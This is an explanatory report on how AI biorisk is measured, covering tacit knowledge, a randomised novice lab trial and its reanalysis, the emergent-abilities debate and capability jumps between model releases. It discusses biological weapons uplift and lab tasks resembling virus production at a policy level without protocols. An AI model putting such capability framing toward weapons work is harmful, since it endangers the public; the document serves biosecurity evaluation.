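Anthropic and OpenAI's separate thresholds for known and novel threats reflect the different work each kind requires. Someone making a known weapon can copy an earlier result and check their work against it, while a novel weapon requires research that might fail. A model can cross one threshold but not the other. Marshall and colleagues recount that Anthropic applied its safeguards for known weapons to Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026 but judged that the model had not reached the threshold for novel ones.

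The distinction used to match a difference between kinds of AI. Chatbots spread existing competence to more people, while designing a new organism takes biological design tools, specialised models that predict or generate proteins and genomes. These tools are hard for non-specialists to use. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes how its reporter, who has a PhD in neuroscience, struggled to make sense of the entries in a database of protein structures.

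That practical barrier is getting weaker. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer that he expects AI agents to run the design tools for users and explain the results in plain language. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described AI-designed genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The designs worked in the laboratory and outperformed the best bacteriophages scientists had found. This shows that AI can contribute to something new in biology, but he called the area very narrow, and the result is weak evidence of what a person without laboratory training could do.

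Copying a known weapon can also require original work. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, gives an example from the Soviet weapons programme. A production plant received extensive written instructions and samples from the institute that had designed a weapon, but its staff could not make it. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work alongside them. Adapting the process to the plant's equipment and local conditions then took three more years of experiments, bringing the total to five years, and the final product differed from the original.

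Novel threats are also harder to test for. In a post on the lessons of a laboratory trial with novices, METR (2026) points out that expert teams are harder to recruit and that success is harder to define when nobody has done the work before. Most of the direct evidence on laboratory skill therefore comes from novices attempting established procedures.

### Published facts and tacit knowledge

Published facts are the easiest kind of knowledge to test. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) describes the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions, as covering hazardous knowledge in a textbook-like way. By mid-2025 the best models scored near the top of the test's scale.

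Tacit knowledge is much harder to define. The idea is associated with the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who argued that science depends on both explicit methods and know-how that researchers pick up through shared practice. The blog post *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) explains a definition used at RAND, an American research institute, under which tacit knowledge is knowledge relevant to a technical project that people can't easily put into words. By this definition, knowledge stops being tacit once someone writes it down, so what counts as tacit can change.

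The term "tacit knowledge" also covers several things. Ho and Berg distinguish somatic tacit knowledge, the physical skill people learn by doing. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds habits a scientist may not be aware of, knowledge that a team holds jointly and loses when it splits up, and an organisation's ways of working. A chatbot might supply a missing laboratory tip, but it is less clear how it could replace a team that has worked together for years.

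SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test to measure practical know-how. Its questions are about problems in complex laboratory procedures, and many include images. The writers aimed for questions that matter in practice and can't be answered by searching the internet. The virologists who set the human baseline averaged only about 22%, even though they answered questions in their own specialities and could use the internet.

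TIME's *New Lab Partner* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%. o3 outscored 94% of the virologists on questions from their own fields. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested models on the text-only questions and also found that o3 scored about twice as high as the experts.

This result may mean that much of what scientists call tacit knowledge can be put into words. Jasper Götting, who led the work on the test at SecureBio, told Transformer that the score initially shocked his team. He suggests that people call this knowledge tacit because they need years of experience to connect and remember so many scattered pieces of information, while a language model can do so without that experience.

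Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. They want evaluators to break tacit knowledge down into separate capabilities and test whether a model can explain each one. Their main example is a Norwegian terrorist with no scientific training who learned difficult chemistry from online sources and built a bomb, solving problems as they came up. They argue that his work was more complex than the cell culture and molecular biology used with animal viruses.

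The example shows that a determined amateur can sometimes acquire practical skill without a teacher. But it is a single case, chosen because the man succeeded, so we can't tell from it how many others tried and failed. He also had no help from AI, and if the internet was enough for him, a model might have given someone like him little uplift.

The other reading is that answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a model's advice, however detailed, is still explicit information, and that a user without basic skills can't tell whether it is right or adapt it to the equipment at hand. The score partly supports this worry, since o3 was wrong on more than half of the questions. A novice might spend a week acting on a bad answer that an expert might have recognised. Some developers also accept the distinction. The *Beam Model Technical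 Report* (2026) describes the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability", and notes that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

These two readings are compatible. A written test can cover only the know-how its writers could put into words, so a high score is no evidence about the rest. But the result shows that people can write down more of this know-how than many experts had assumed, and that even a specialist knows only a fraction of what can be written down. Researchers had to put novices in a laboratory to find out how much the rest matters.

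### The Active Site trial

Models clearly help with work at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports one set of experiments in which novices with models outperformed even experts. People disagree about models' effect on hands-on work. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest trial of hands-on work so far in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial in detail.

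The team recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone, using harmless materials, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

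The participants received no instruction beyond safety training and a four-hour course on using AI. They knew what they had to produce, but had to find a method and choose the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The models, which included o3, came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The scientists who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

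The main measure was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with a model (5.2%) succeeded at all three, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The table gives success rates for each task from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* and ratios from Hong and colleagues. A ratio above 1 means the group with a model did better.

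| Task | With a model | Internet alone | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
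| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The interval for the core tasks ranges from models cutting the success rate to a quarter to models raising it 2.6-fold. At the higher figure, about 17% of novices would succeed with a model, compared with 6.6% without one. Two more successes in the group with a model would have put that group ahead.

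The trial had little statistical power because so few people succeeded. Its designers had planned for success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with a model. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the rate they saw in the internet group, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. So the result is fairly good evidence against the very large effect the designers had planned for, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

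Other measures point to a modest benefit. The group with an AI model got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked across four tasks, and its members succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. Using a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raises the chance of success at a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low success rates, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. The estimate is also for single tasks, and small gains at each one don't guarantee a detectable gain in end-to-end success.

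The group with a model was 14 percentage points ahead in cell culture and slightly behind in cloning, the reverse of the pattern the designers had expected. They had predicted a gain of only five points in cell culture, which depends heavily on manual technique and a trained eye, and 27 points in cloning, where much of the work consists of reading sequences and choosing materials. These single-task differences are uncertain, but they do not support the simple view that models help with thinking and not with hands-on work.

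Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Revill and Jefferson argue that communications technology has partly eroded the barrier posed by tacit knowledge. Video is an obvious way this could happen, because viewers can watch someone else's hands. The internet group could use video too, so the trial measured only what models added to that help.

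### Why the trial and the test disagree

The trial included some models that had outscored virologists a few months earlier. One explanation is that specialists wrote the test questions in technical language and included the relevant details, whereas a novice may not know which details matter or what to ask next. METR notes that such a trial measures both the model's ability and the participants' skill at using it. Two-fifths of the participants with access to a model never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. But participants who uploaded more images or used the models more did no better at cell culture, so lack of use is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

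Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected a larger effect. In a companion survey, they predicted success rates of 12% with the internet and 27% with a model. METR reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that respondents' forecasts of biological risk also moved closer together after they saw the result and each other's answers.

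How much the novices' failure should lower estimates of future risk depends on why they failed. If they lacked manual skill, a better chatbot might not help them much, and the barrier could last for years. But if they failed because the model gave them bad advice, the next model might remove the barrier even if novices' manual skill doesn't improve.

### What the reanalysis found

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, published a reanalysis of the cloning task, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They reviewed participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. They focused on how participants chose which pieces of DNA to combine and how to combine them, an early step that involves no manual skill. Someone who gets this step wrong will fail however good their technique is.

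Of the 77 people with a model, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones, but only 12 then succeeded at the task. It therefore looked as if nearly everyone who requested materials could choose the right ones, and most then failed at the lab work.

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, and the right ones were only part of the order. Rodriguez and colleagues looked instead at what each person had used in their last attempt. Of the 60 people, 27 had used a wrong combination, and four more had used the right pieces with the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded.

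| | Original coding | Revised coding |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Made a choice that could work | 56 (93%) | 29 (48%) |
| Succeeded, as a share of those who made such a choice | 12 (21%) | 12 (41%) |
| Failed at the choice | 4 | 31 |
| Failed later | 44 | 17 |

The number of successes is the same in both columns, but the main source of failure differs. The original coding attributes 44 of the 48 failures to the work after the choice, while the revised coding attributes only 17. The larger obstacle was the choice itself, which people could make at a computer with advice from a model.

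The conversations suggest that the models were often at fault. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and Hong and colleagues had already reported that the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The reanalysis also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. If everyone who requested materials had chosen workable ones, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people (32%) in the group with a model would have completed the cloning task instead of 12, compared with 18% of the internet group.

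That figure is probably too high. The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful or better at lab work, so the others might have succeeded less often even with perfect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how the others would have done, and say only that the hands-on success rate "could be as high as 41%". A wrong choice also doesn't always result from bad advice, since a participant can ask the model a poor question or ignore a good answer. The revised numbers cover only the people who had a model, so they don't show how often the internet group made the same mistake.

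Cloning was also one of three core tasks. Only 18% of the people with a model produced the virus, so better advice on cloning would not by itself have led to many more end-to-end successes. Even with the right choice, 17 of the 29 people failed, so manual skill may well remain an obstacle.

The trial was easier than a real project in some ways. Participants had a working laboratory and didn't have to obtain equipment or materials, and they did the tasks separately instead of joining them into one continuous process. It was also harder in some ways, because participants had only eight weeks and couldn't study outside the sessions or ask another person for help. A determined attacker might have more time and motivation.

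The reanalysis therefore weakens the case that a lack of manual skill explains the 2025 result, but it doesn't show how much a newer model would help. Correct advice in a replayed conversation is good evidence that a model can remove one obstacle. Measuring the effect on finished work would require another trial with 2026 models and new participants.

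## Whether models improve smoothly or in jumps

People who disagree about jumps in AI ability are often comparing different things. A jump with model size means that a large model can do something that smaller models built in the same way can't. A jump during training means that one version of a model fails at a task and a slightly later version of the same model succeeds. A jump between releases is a large difference in ability between a company's successive products, which may differ in size, training data, training method and the software around the model. Some people also call it a jump when progress shifts from easy tasks to hard ones, so that models start improving quickly at work they could barely attempt before.

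Capability thresholds apply to the models that companies build and release, so jumps between releases matter most for thresholds. Most of the research is about how capabilities change with model size and during training, because academics can train a family of small models but can't repeat a company's training. Those results don't necessarily apply to changes between releases. For example, a model could gain a skill suddenly halfway through its training, and users wouldn't notice because they see only the finished model.

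### Training loss and its smooth decline

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a text. At each position, it gives every possible next token a probability. The training loss measures how badly it predicts. For a single token, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 0.11 if it was 90%, and it would be 0 at 100%. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average loss over a huge amount of text.

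This average falls very regularly as models get bigger. A power law describes it well:

L(N) = (N/c)^α

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, c is a constant and α is a negative number. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in N multiplies the loss by the same factor. If α were −0.3, that factor would be one half, and three tenfold increases would reduce a loss of 0.8 to 0.4, then 0.2, then 0.1. Similar laws relate the loss to the amount of training data and computing power.

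Curves of this kind hold over more than a ten-million-fold range, as Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) point out in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. A developer can therefore train a few small models and forecast the loss of a much larger one. But the loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a biosecurity team can't use it to tell whether the model can work out why an experiment failed. Wei and colleagues collected cases in which a particular ability seemed not to follow the smooth curve.

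### The claim that abilities emerge

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Performance stays near chance until models pass a certain size, then climbs well above chance.

Their examples came from several model families. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 68 billion. On MMLU, an exam that covers 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Some techniques also helped only large models. For instance, asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering did not help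 below roughly 100 billion parameters.

Experts can misread why a model fails a task. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, when given one example. Its creators suggested that the model's basic design might be the reason and proposed training a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the major changes they had suggested.

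The difference between GPT-3 and LaMDA also shows that an ability doesn't emerge at the same size in every model family. Wei and colleagues acknowledged this, and expected that better training data could let smaller models acquire the same abilities. Their claim was only about what researchers could have predicted from the models they had.

They also anticipated the main objection, which is that many of the tests gave credit only for a completely correct answer and so could hide gradual improvement. On six of the tasks, they found that even among small models, larger ones gave the right answer more probability, although their scores stayed near chance. But they thought this explained only part of the pattern, because sudden gains also appeared on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long answer, and because the gradual improvement gave no way to predict when scores would rise sharply.

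### The reply: blame the scoring

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo developed this objection into a full alternative explanation. Their argument has four premises:

1. The loss per token falls smoothly as models grow.
2. The chance of getting a single token right is exp(−loss), so it rises smoothly too.
3. Many tests give credit only if a whole sequence of tokens is right. If a model must get L tokens right, and its errors are independent, its chance of success is p^L, where p is its chance on each token.
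4. Tests contain a limited number of questions, and researchers have only a few sizes of model to compare. Very low scores therefore look like zero, and much of the climb falls in the gaps between models.

If all four hold, a score can appear to jump without any sudden change inside the models. The table shows the calculation for a ten-token answer.

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Average wrong tokens out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
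|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

Going from 0.50 to 0.80 removes three of the model's five errors but raises the score for whole answers by only 11 points. Going from 0.80 to 0.95 removes another 1.5 errors and raises the score by 49 points. Someone who looked only at the last column would think the model had suddenly learned the task, even though the number of wrong tokens fell steadily.

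The number of questions matters most when success is rare. A model with a 0.50 chance of getting each token right gets about one ten-token answer in 1,000 completely right, so it will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten. This floor effect hides real differences between weak models, and a ceiling effect does the same for strong models at the top of a test's range. The number of models matters too. When Schaeffer and colleagues ran their tests, OpenAI offered the GPT-3 family in four sizes, and the largest model was 26 times as big as the next, a gap so wide that even gradual improvement would look like a single jump.

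When answers are longer, accuracy starts to rise at a larger model size. To keep the same chance of a fully correct answer, a model needs one-tenth of the loss per token if the answer is ten tokens long instead of one. If each tenfold increase in size halves the loss, cutting it to a tenth takes about 3.3 tenfold increases, so the model has to be some 2,000 times larger. Under this formula, the curve for the longer answer is no steeper when plotted against the logarithm of size, but it starts rising later, so many smaller models score near zero even though their loss is falling.

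### How well the reply holds up

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. They kept the GPT-3 models' answers and changed only the scoring. When they counted the wrong tokens instead of checking whether the whole answer was right, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but added more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. Accuracy also fell as answers got longer, roughly as p^L predicts.

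Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests on which other researchers had reported emergent abilities. Over 92% of the reported cases used one of two scoring methods, one that requires an exact match and one that gives a mark only if the model's top choice is correct. When they rescored LaMDA's answers using the probability it gave each option instead of right-or-wrong marks, its jumps disappeared. This is stronger evidence than the percentage, since those two methods could simply be the most common ways to score a test. They also created jumps where nobody had reported any. A network that recognises handwritten digits improves gradually as it gets bigger, but seems to acquire the ability suddenly if it gets credit only for classifying a whole batch correctly.

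The third premise is false as it stands, as the paper acknowledges. Errors usually aren't independent. For example, a model that doesn't know how to carry a digit will get several digits wrong at once. In the extreme case where a model gets either all ten tokens right or all ten wrong, its chance of getting the whole answer right is p, and the sharp rise in the last column disappears. The formula is an approximation that happened to fit the arithmetic results well.

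As language models are scaled up, their loss on large amounts of mixed text declines smoothly. This is well established, but it doesn't follow that loss on one particular task also declines smoothly. If it doesn't, a score that gives partial credit won't remove the jump. Schaeffer and colleagues tested a few tasks and model families and showed that some reported emergent abilities came from the scoring. They stated that they weren't claiming that language models can't have emergent abilities.

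An article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) presented the result under a heading that said artificial general intelligence "will be foreseeable", which goes well beyond the evidence. A smooth measure helps a forecaster only if someone tracks it and knows how to use it to predict the result that matters. The strict score may also be the right one for the purpose, because a long number with one wrong digit is still wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

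### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Removing sharp jumps doesn't make capabilities predictable. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues asked why training loss is so much easier to predict than performance on multiple-choice tests. They tested five model families, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve well-known benchmarks.

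A multiple-choice score depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. If it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. The probability of the right answer is the same in both cases, so even a perfect forecast of that probability wouldn't be enough to predict the score.

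A larger model can even miss a question that a smaller one gets right, despite giving the right answer a higher probability. For example, a small model might give the right answer a probability of 0.3 and the most likely wrong answer 0.2, while a larger model gives them 0.4 and 0.5 and so picks the wrong one. This could plausibly happen, because Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as models get more computing power, and that for any given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude.

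In one study using difficult school science questions, the logarithm of the probability that models assigned to the right answer correlated closely with computing power (above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. Comparing the right answer's probability with those of the other options reduced that share to about 40%. Scoring answers only as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

The probability-based score that had removed LaMDA's jumps in the 2023 study didn't restore the lost predictability, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Fluctuations in those probabilities don't cancel out over many questions, because extra probability on a wrong option changes whether the answer is marked correct only if that option was already close to overtaking the right one. A forecaster would therefore need to predict the probability of every option on every question.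 The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which tests hazardous knowledge, is also multiple-choice, so its scores probably have the same weakness, although the 2024 study didn't include it.

### Jumps that remain under a continuous measure

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) predicts that a jump should disappear when a right-or-wrong score is replaced with a continuous measure. More recent experiments with small models have found some jumps that remain even with a continuous measure.

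Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained models of each size many times, changing only the random numbers that set the starting parameters and the order of the training data. In one task, models trained on addition problems of up to 35 digits and were tested on problems of 40 digits. At many sizes, the results fell into two groups, models that had learned a general method and models that had not. The share that succeeded rose gradually as the models got bigger.

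This could produce an apparent jump for anyone who trains only one model of each size, as companies generally do with their largest models. Suppose that 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% of training runs succeed at four increasing sizes. A laboratory that trains one model at each size has about a 71% chance of seeing only failures up to some size and only successes above it, and it would conclude that the ability emerges at the first successful size. Another laboratory using the same method could easily see the change at a different size, and neither would notice that the chance of success had risen steadily.

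The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of loss. They found the same pattern in a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which they partly reset 80 times and then trained on a mixture of news and MMLU exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some models scored near zero and others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. The low-scoring models had failed to learn the format of a multiple-choice answer. The difference between the groups is real, but such a jump in a test score needn't mean that a model has learned anything new about the subject.

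In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed the same kind of event within single training runs. They used Pythia, a public family of models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts for each. The tasks were simple. In one, the model saw a sequence of numbers, then the same sequence without its last number, which it had to supply.

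The researchers tracked the probability that the model gave to the correct token, a continuous measure that should show gradual improvement where right-or-wrong scoring shows a jump. The probability still stayed very low for much of the training, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. For most of the run, these copies were 1,000 steps apart, out of 143,000, so the rise took less than 1% of the training.

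The time of the jump depended on the random start. Some of the smaller models never learned the repetition task, while all ten models learned it at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, but a model's size wasn't enough to predict when a particular run would learn it.

Baherwani and colleagues also linked the jump to a change in the models' attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, they focused on the tokens that the task required. Copying the new attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump recovered most of the missing performance. Because this specific internal change was enough to cause most of the jump, it is hard to dismiss the jump as a product of the scoring.

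Another small-scale experiment suggests the same. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and the range of vocabulary in a model's output, broke from their earlier trends at the same point in training.

### What small models can show about large ones

These experiments refute the claim that a continuous measure will always smooth out a jump. They also show one way a real jump can happen, which is useful because much of the earlier debate was about the shape of graphs.

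Baherwani and colleagues' results on Pythia models are much weaker evidence about the most advanced models. GPT-3, from 2020, was already more than 400 times the size of the largest Pythia model in the study, and Baherwani and colleagues say they don't know whether their results extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities. Repeating a sequence depends on a few attention patterns, whereas diagnosing a failed experiment presumably draws on many facts and skills, which a model could acquire at different times.

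Even for a simple task, the jumps for different examples came at different points in training, so the researchers looked mainly at single examples. A score averaged over hundreds of examples would rise more gradually than the probability for any one of them.

The effect of size is also partly reassuring, because all of the larger models learned the repetition task. Luck should therefore matter very little for such simple skills in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. It might still matter for skills at the edge of what that model can learn. Testing this would require training a very large model many times from different random starts, which Zhao and colleagues describe as prohibitively expensive.

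A jump in a continuous measure of a model's output could still have gradual causes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhilin Zhao, 2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes small models that learn clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Such a model first memorises its training examples and gets new ones wrong for a long time, then quite suddenly gets them right. Before the sudden improvement, the internal structure that will solve the problem slowly forms. Researchers could measure this progress because they knew from the mathematics of clock arithmetic what structure to look for. Nobody has a comparable description of the internal structure a model needs to give good advice on laboratory work.

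### Whether smooth averages hide many small jumps

The smooth decline in training loss can be consistent with sudden gains in single skills. Baherwani and colleagues favour the explanation that a model learns a very large number of separate skills, each abruptly, and the sum of these small steps looks like a smooth curve.

Suppose a model learns 1,000 skills at random times during training, and each one lowers its loss by 0.001. If researchers divide the training into 100 equal periods, the model will learn about ten skills in each, usually between seven and thirteen. The loss will fall by about 0.010 per period, and its graph will look almost straight, even though the model learned each skill in an instant. A dangerous skill among them would account for a thousandth of the total decline.

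In one experiment, Baherwani and colleagues showed part of this process on a small scale by training a model on an artificial task with 16 separate parts. The total loss stayed flat for long periods, then dropped sharply when the model learned one of the parts. These steps were visible in the total because the task had so few parts, and they would blend together if it had thousands.

A smooth average can't show whether large language models learn skills in small jumps or gradually, because both can produce a smooth curve. Broad indexes of capability have the same limitation. The nearly straight line that Ho and colleagues found for the best models summarises 38 benchmarks. It is good evidence that overall ability hasn't jumped, but a single ability could have appeared suddenly without noticeably changing the line.

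Whether a test score rises gradually or in jumps depends on how many of the questions rely on the same skills. If 100 questions draw on 100 unrelated skills, the score will rise gradually even if the model learns each skill suddenly. If 60 of the questions depend on one skill the model lacks, the score could rise by as much as 60 points once the model learns it. A question may also require several skills together, and the model will keep failing it until it has nearly all of those skills.

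A test can therefore make smooth learning look sudden, or the reverse. Zhilin Zhao adds that both explanations can be true of the same ability, because a model may gradually learn the parts and then combine them in a new way, while the test may record only the final success. Evaluators could learn more from a test of hazardous knowledge by publishing the total score along with results for each group of questions that need the same skill.

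### From one release to the next

Evidence about released models is scarcer. The most careful study, *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, August 2026), examined the impression that progress has moved to harder tasks. It compared models from before and after September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of the "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering.

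METR's data seem to show a dramatic change at about that time. The table shows how much success rates rose, in percentage points a year, on tasks that take humans different lengths of time. The last column gives the rise the researchers calculated for the later period from a success curve in which a single ability grows and nothing else changes.

| Human time for the task | Before September 2024 | After | Predicted from one rising ability |
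|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 10 | About 0 | 2 |
| 1 to 4 minutes | 18 | 17 | 31 |
| 4 to 15 minutes | 12 | 22 | 29 |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 39 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 26 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 13 |

In the earlier period, models improved fastest on tasks of one to four minutes. Later, they improved fastest on tasks of 15 to 60 minutes, and progress on tasks of over four hours went from almost none to 21 points a year. A single rising ability predicts most of this shift, including which group of tasks would improve fastest, even though it looks as though models had suddenly learned to do long tasks.

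The curve relating a model's success rate to its ability is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Suppose a model succeeds 73% of the time on an easy task and 5% of the time on a hard one. If its ability rises by two logits, the success rates become 95% and 27%, a gain of 22 points on each. If ability rises by another two logits, the easy task gains only 4 points, because it is near the ceiling, while the hard one gains 46. Progress seems to have slowed on the easy task and sped up on the hard one, even though ability rose by the same amount both times.

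The prediction is much too high for tasks of one to four minutes, and too low by about eight points a year for tasks of over four hours. The second error matters more for dangerous abilities, because it could mean that newer models are better at hard tasks than their general ability suggests. METR's data can't confirm this, because the newer models also ran with newer harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps), and better harnesses could have produced the extra gain.

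To remove that uncertainty, Meng and colleagues turned to LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of problems from programming contests on which models write their answers directly, without a harness. They had results for 66 models on 1,055 problems, which people had sorted into easy, medium and hard. They estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems alone, and then checked how it did on the 350 hard ones. In simplified form, their formula adds one term to the success curve:

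ln(P/(1 − P)) = C − D + δ

C and D are ability and difficulty, as before, and δ is an extra gain that applies only when a model from after September 2024 attempts a hard problem. If a single rising ability explained all the results, δ would be zero. The main estimate of δ is 0.40 logits, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.67 allowing for the choice of problems. Adding 0.40 logits multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5, which raises the success rate on hard problems from roughly 18% to 25%. A forecast based on the newer models' results on easier problems would have missed about a quarter of their successes on the hard ones.

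The estimate is cautious in one respect, because it assumes that the success curve is equally steep for hard problems and for the rest. The paper's data suggest that the curve is somewhat flatter for hard problems, which would put the extra gain at 0.74 logits. The extra gain would disappear only if the curve for hard problems were about a fifth steeper.

The estimate is less secure in another respect, because much of it comes from one company. Without OpenAI's models, it falls by two-thirds, from 0.45 to 0.15 logits (both before a small statistical correction). When Meng and colleagues allowed for the choice of companies, the interval ran from −0.25 to 0.73, which includes zero. With only eleven families of models, that test has little power to detect an effect. The result is good evidence about the models in the sample but weaker evidence about another developer's next model.

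The extra gain on hard problems, beyond what models' general ability implied, looks gradual rather than sudden. When the researchers dropped the dividing date and let the advantage on hard problems change over time, it grew by about one logit a year.

The newer models differ in size and computing used per answer as well as in training, so the study doesn't isolate the cause. Meng and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that reasoning may help most with problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. If so, a similar gain is less likely in laboratory biology, where checking an answer can take weeks, than in finding software flaws, where a model can often run the program to check whether an attack works.

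## What tests of hazardous tasks show about the pace of progress

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI published two system cards, a developer's reports on its models' safety tests, eight weeks apart. The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, had similar scores on most biology tests, but Astra was far better at hacking. Progress on hazardous tasks doesn't follow one pattern. Some series of results look steady and a few look sudden. Others show little about the pace because scores are at the floor or ceiling, the test has too few tasks, or evaluators replaced the test before a trend could form.

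### Knowledge tests from 2021 to 2026

In an early series from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the share of microbiology questions that models answered correctly rose from about 5% in 2021 to about 60% in 2023. Either a jump or steady progress in ability could produce this 55-point gain. On the success curve, 5% is about −2.9 logits and 60% is about 0.4, and a model halfway between them would score 22%. Progress at a constant pace would therefore add 17 points in the first year and 38 in the second. The two end points alone can't show whether ability rose evenly in between.

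The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), whose questions cover biology, chemistry and cyber operations, is now mainly of historical interest. Ho and Berg found that the best models were near the top of its scale by mid-2025. At that level, a few errors in the answer key can hide a real gain in ability. SecureBio's late-2026 question sets are all harder than WMDP.

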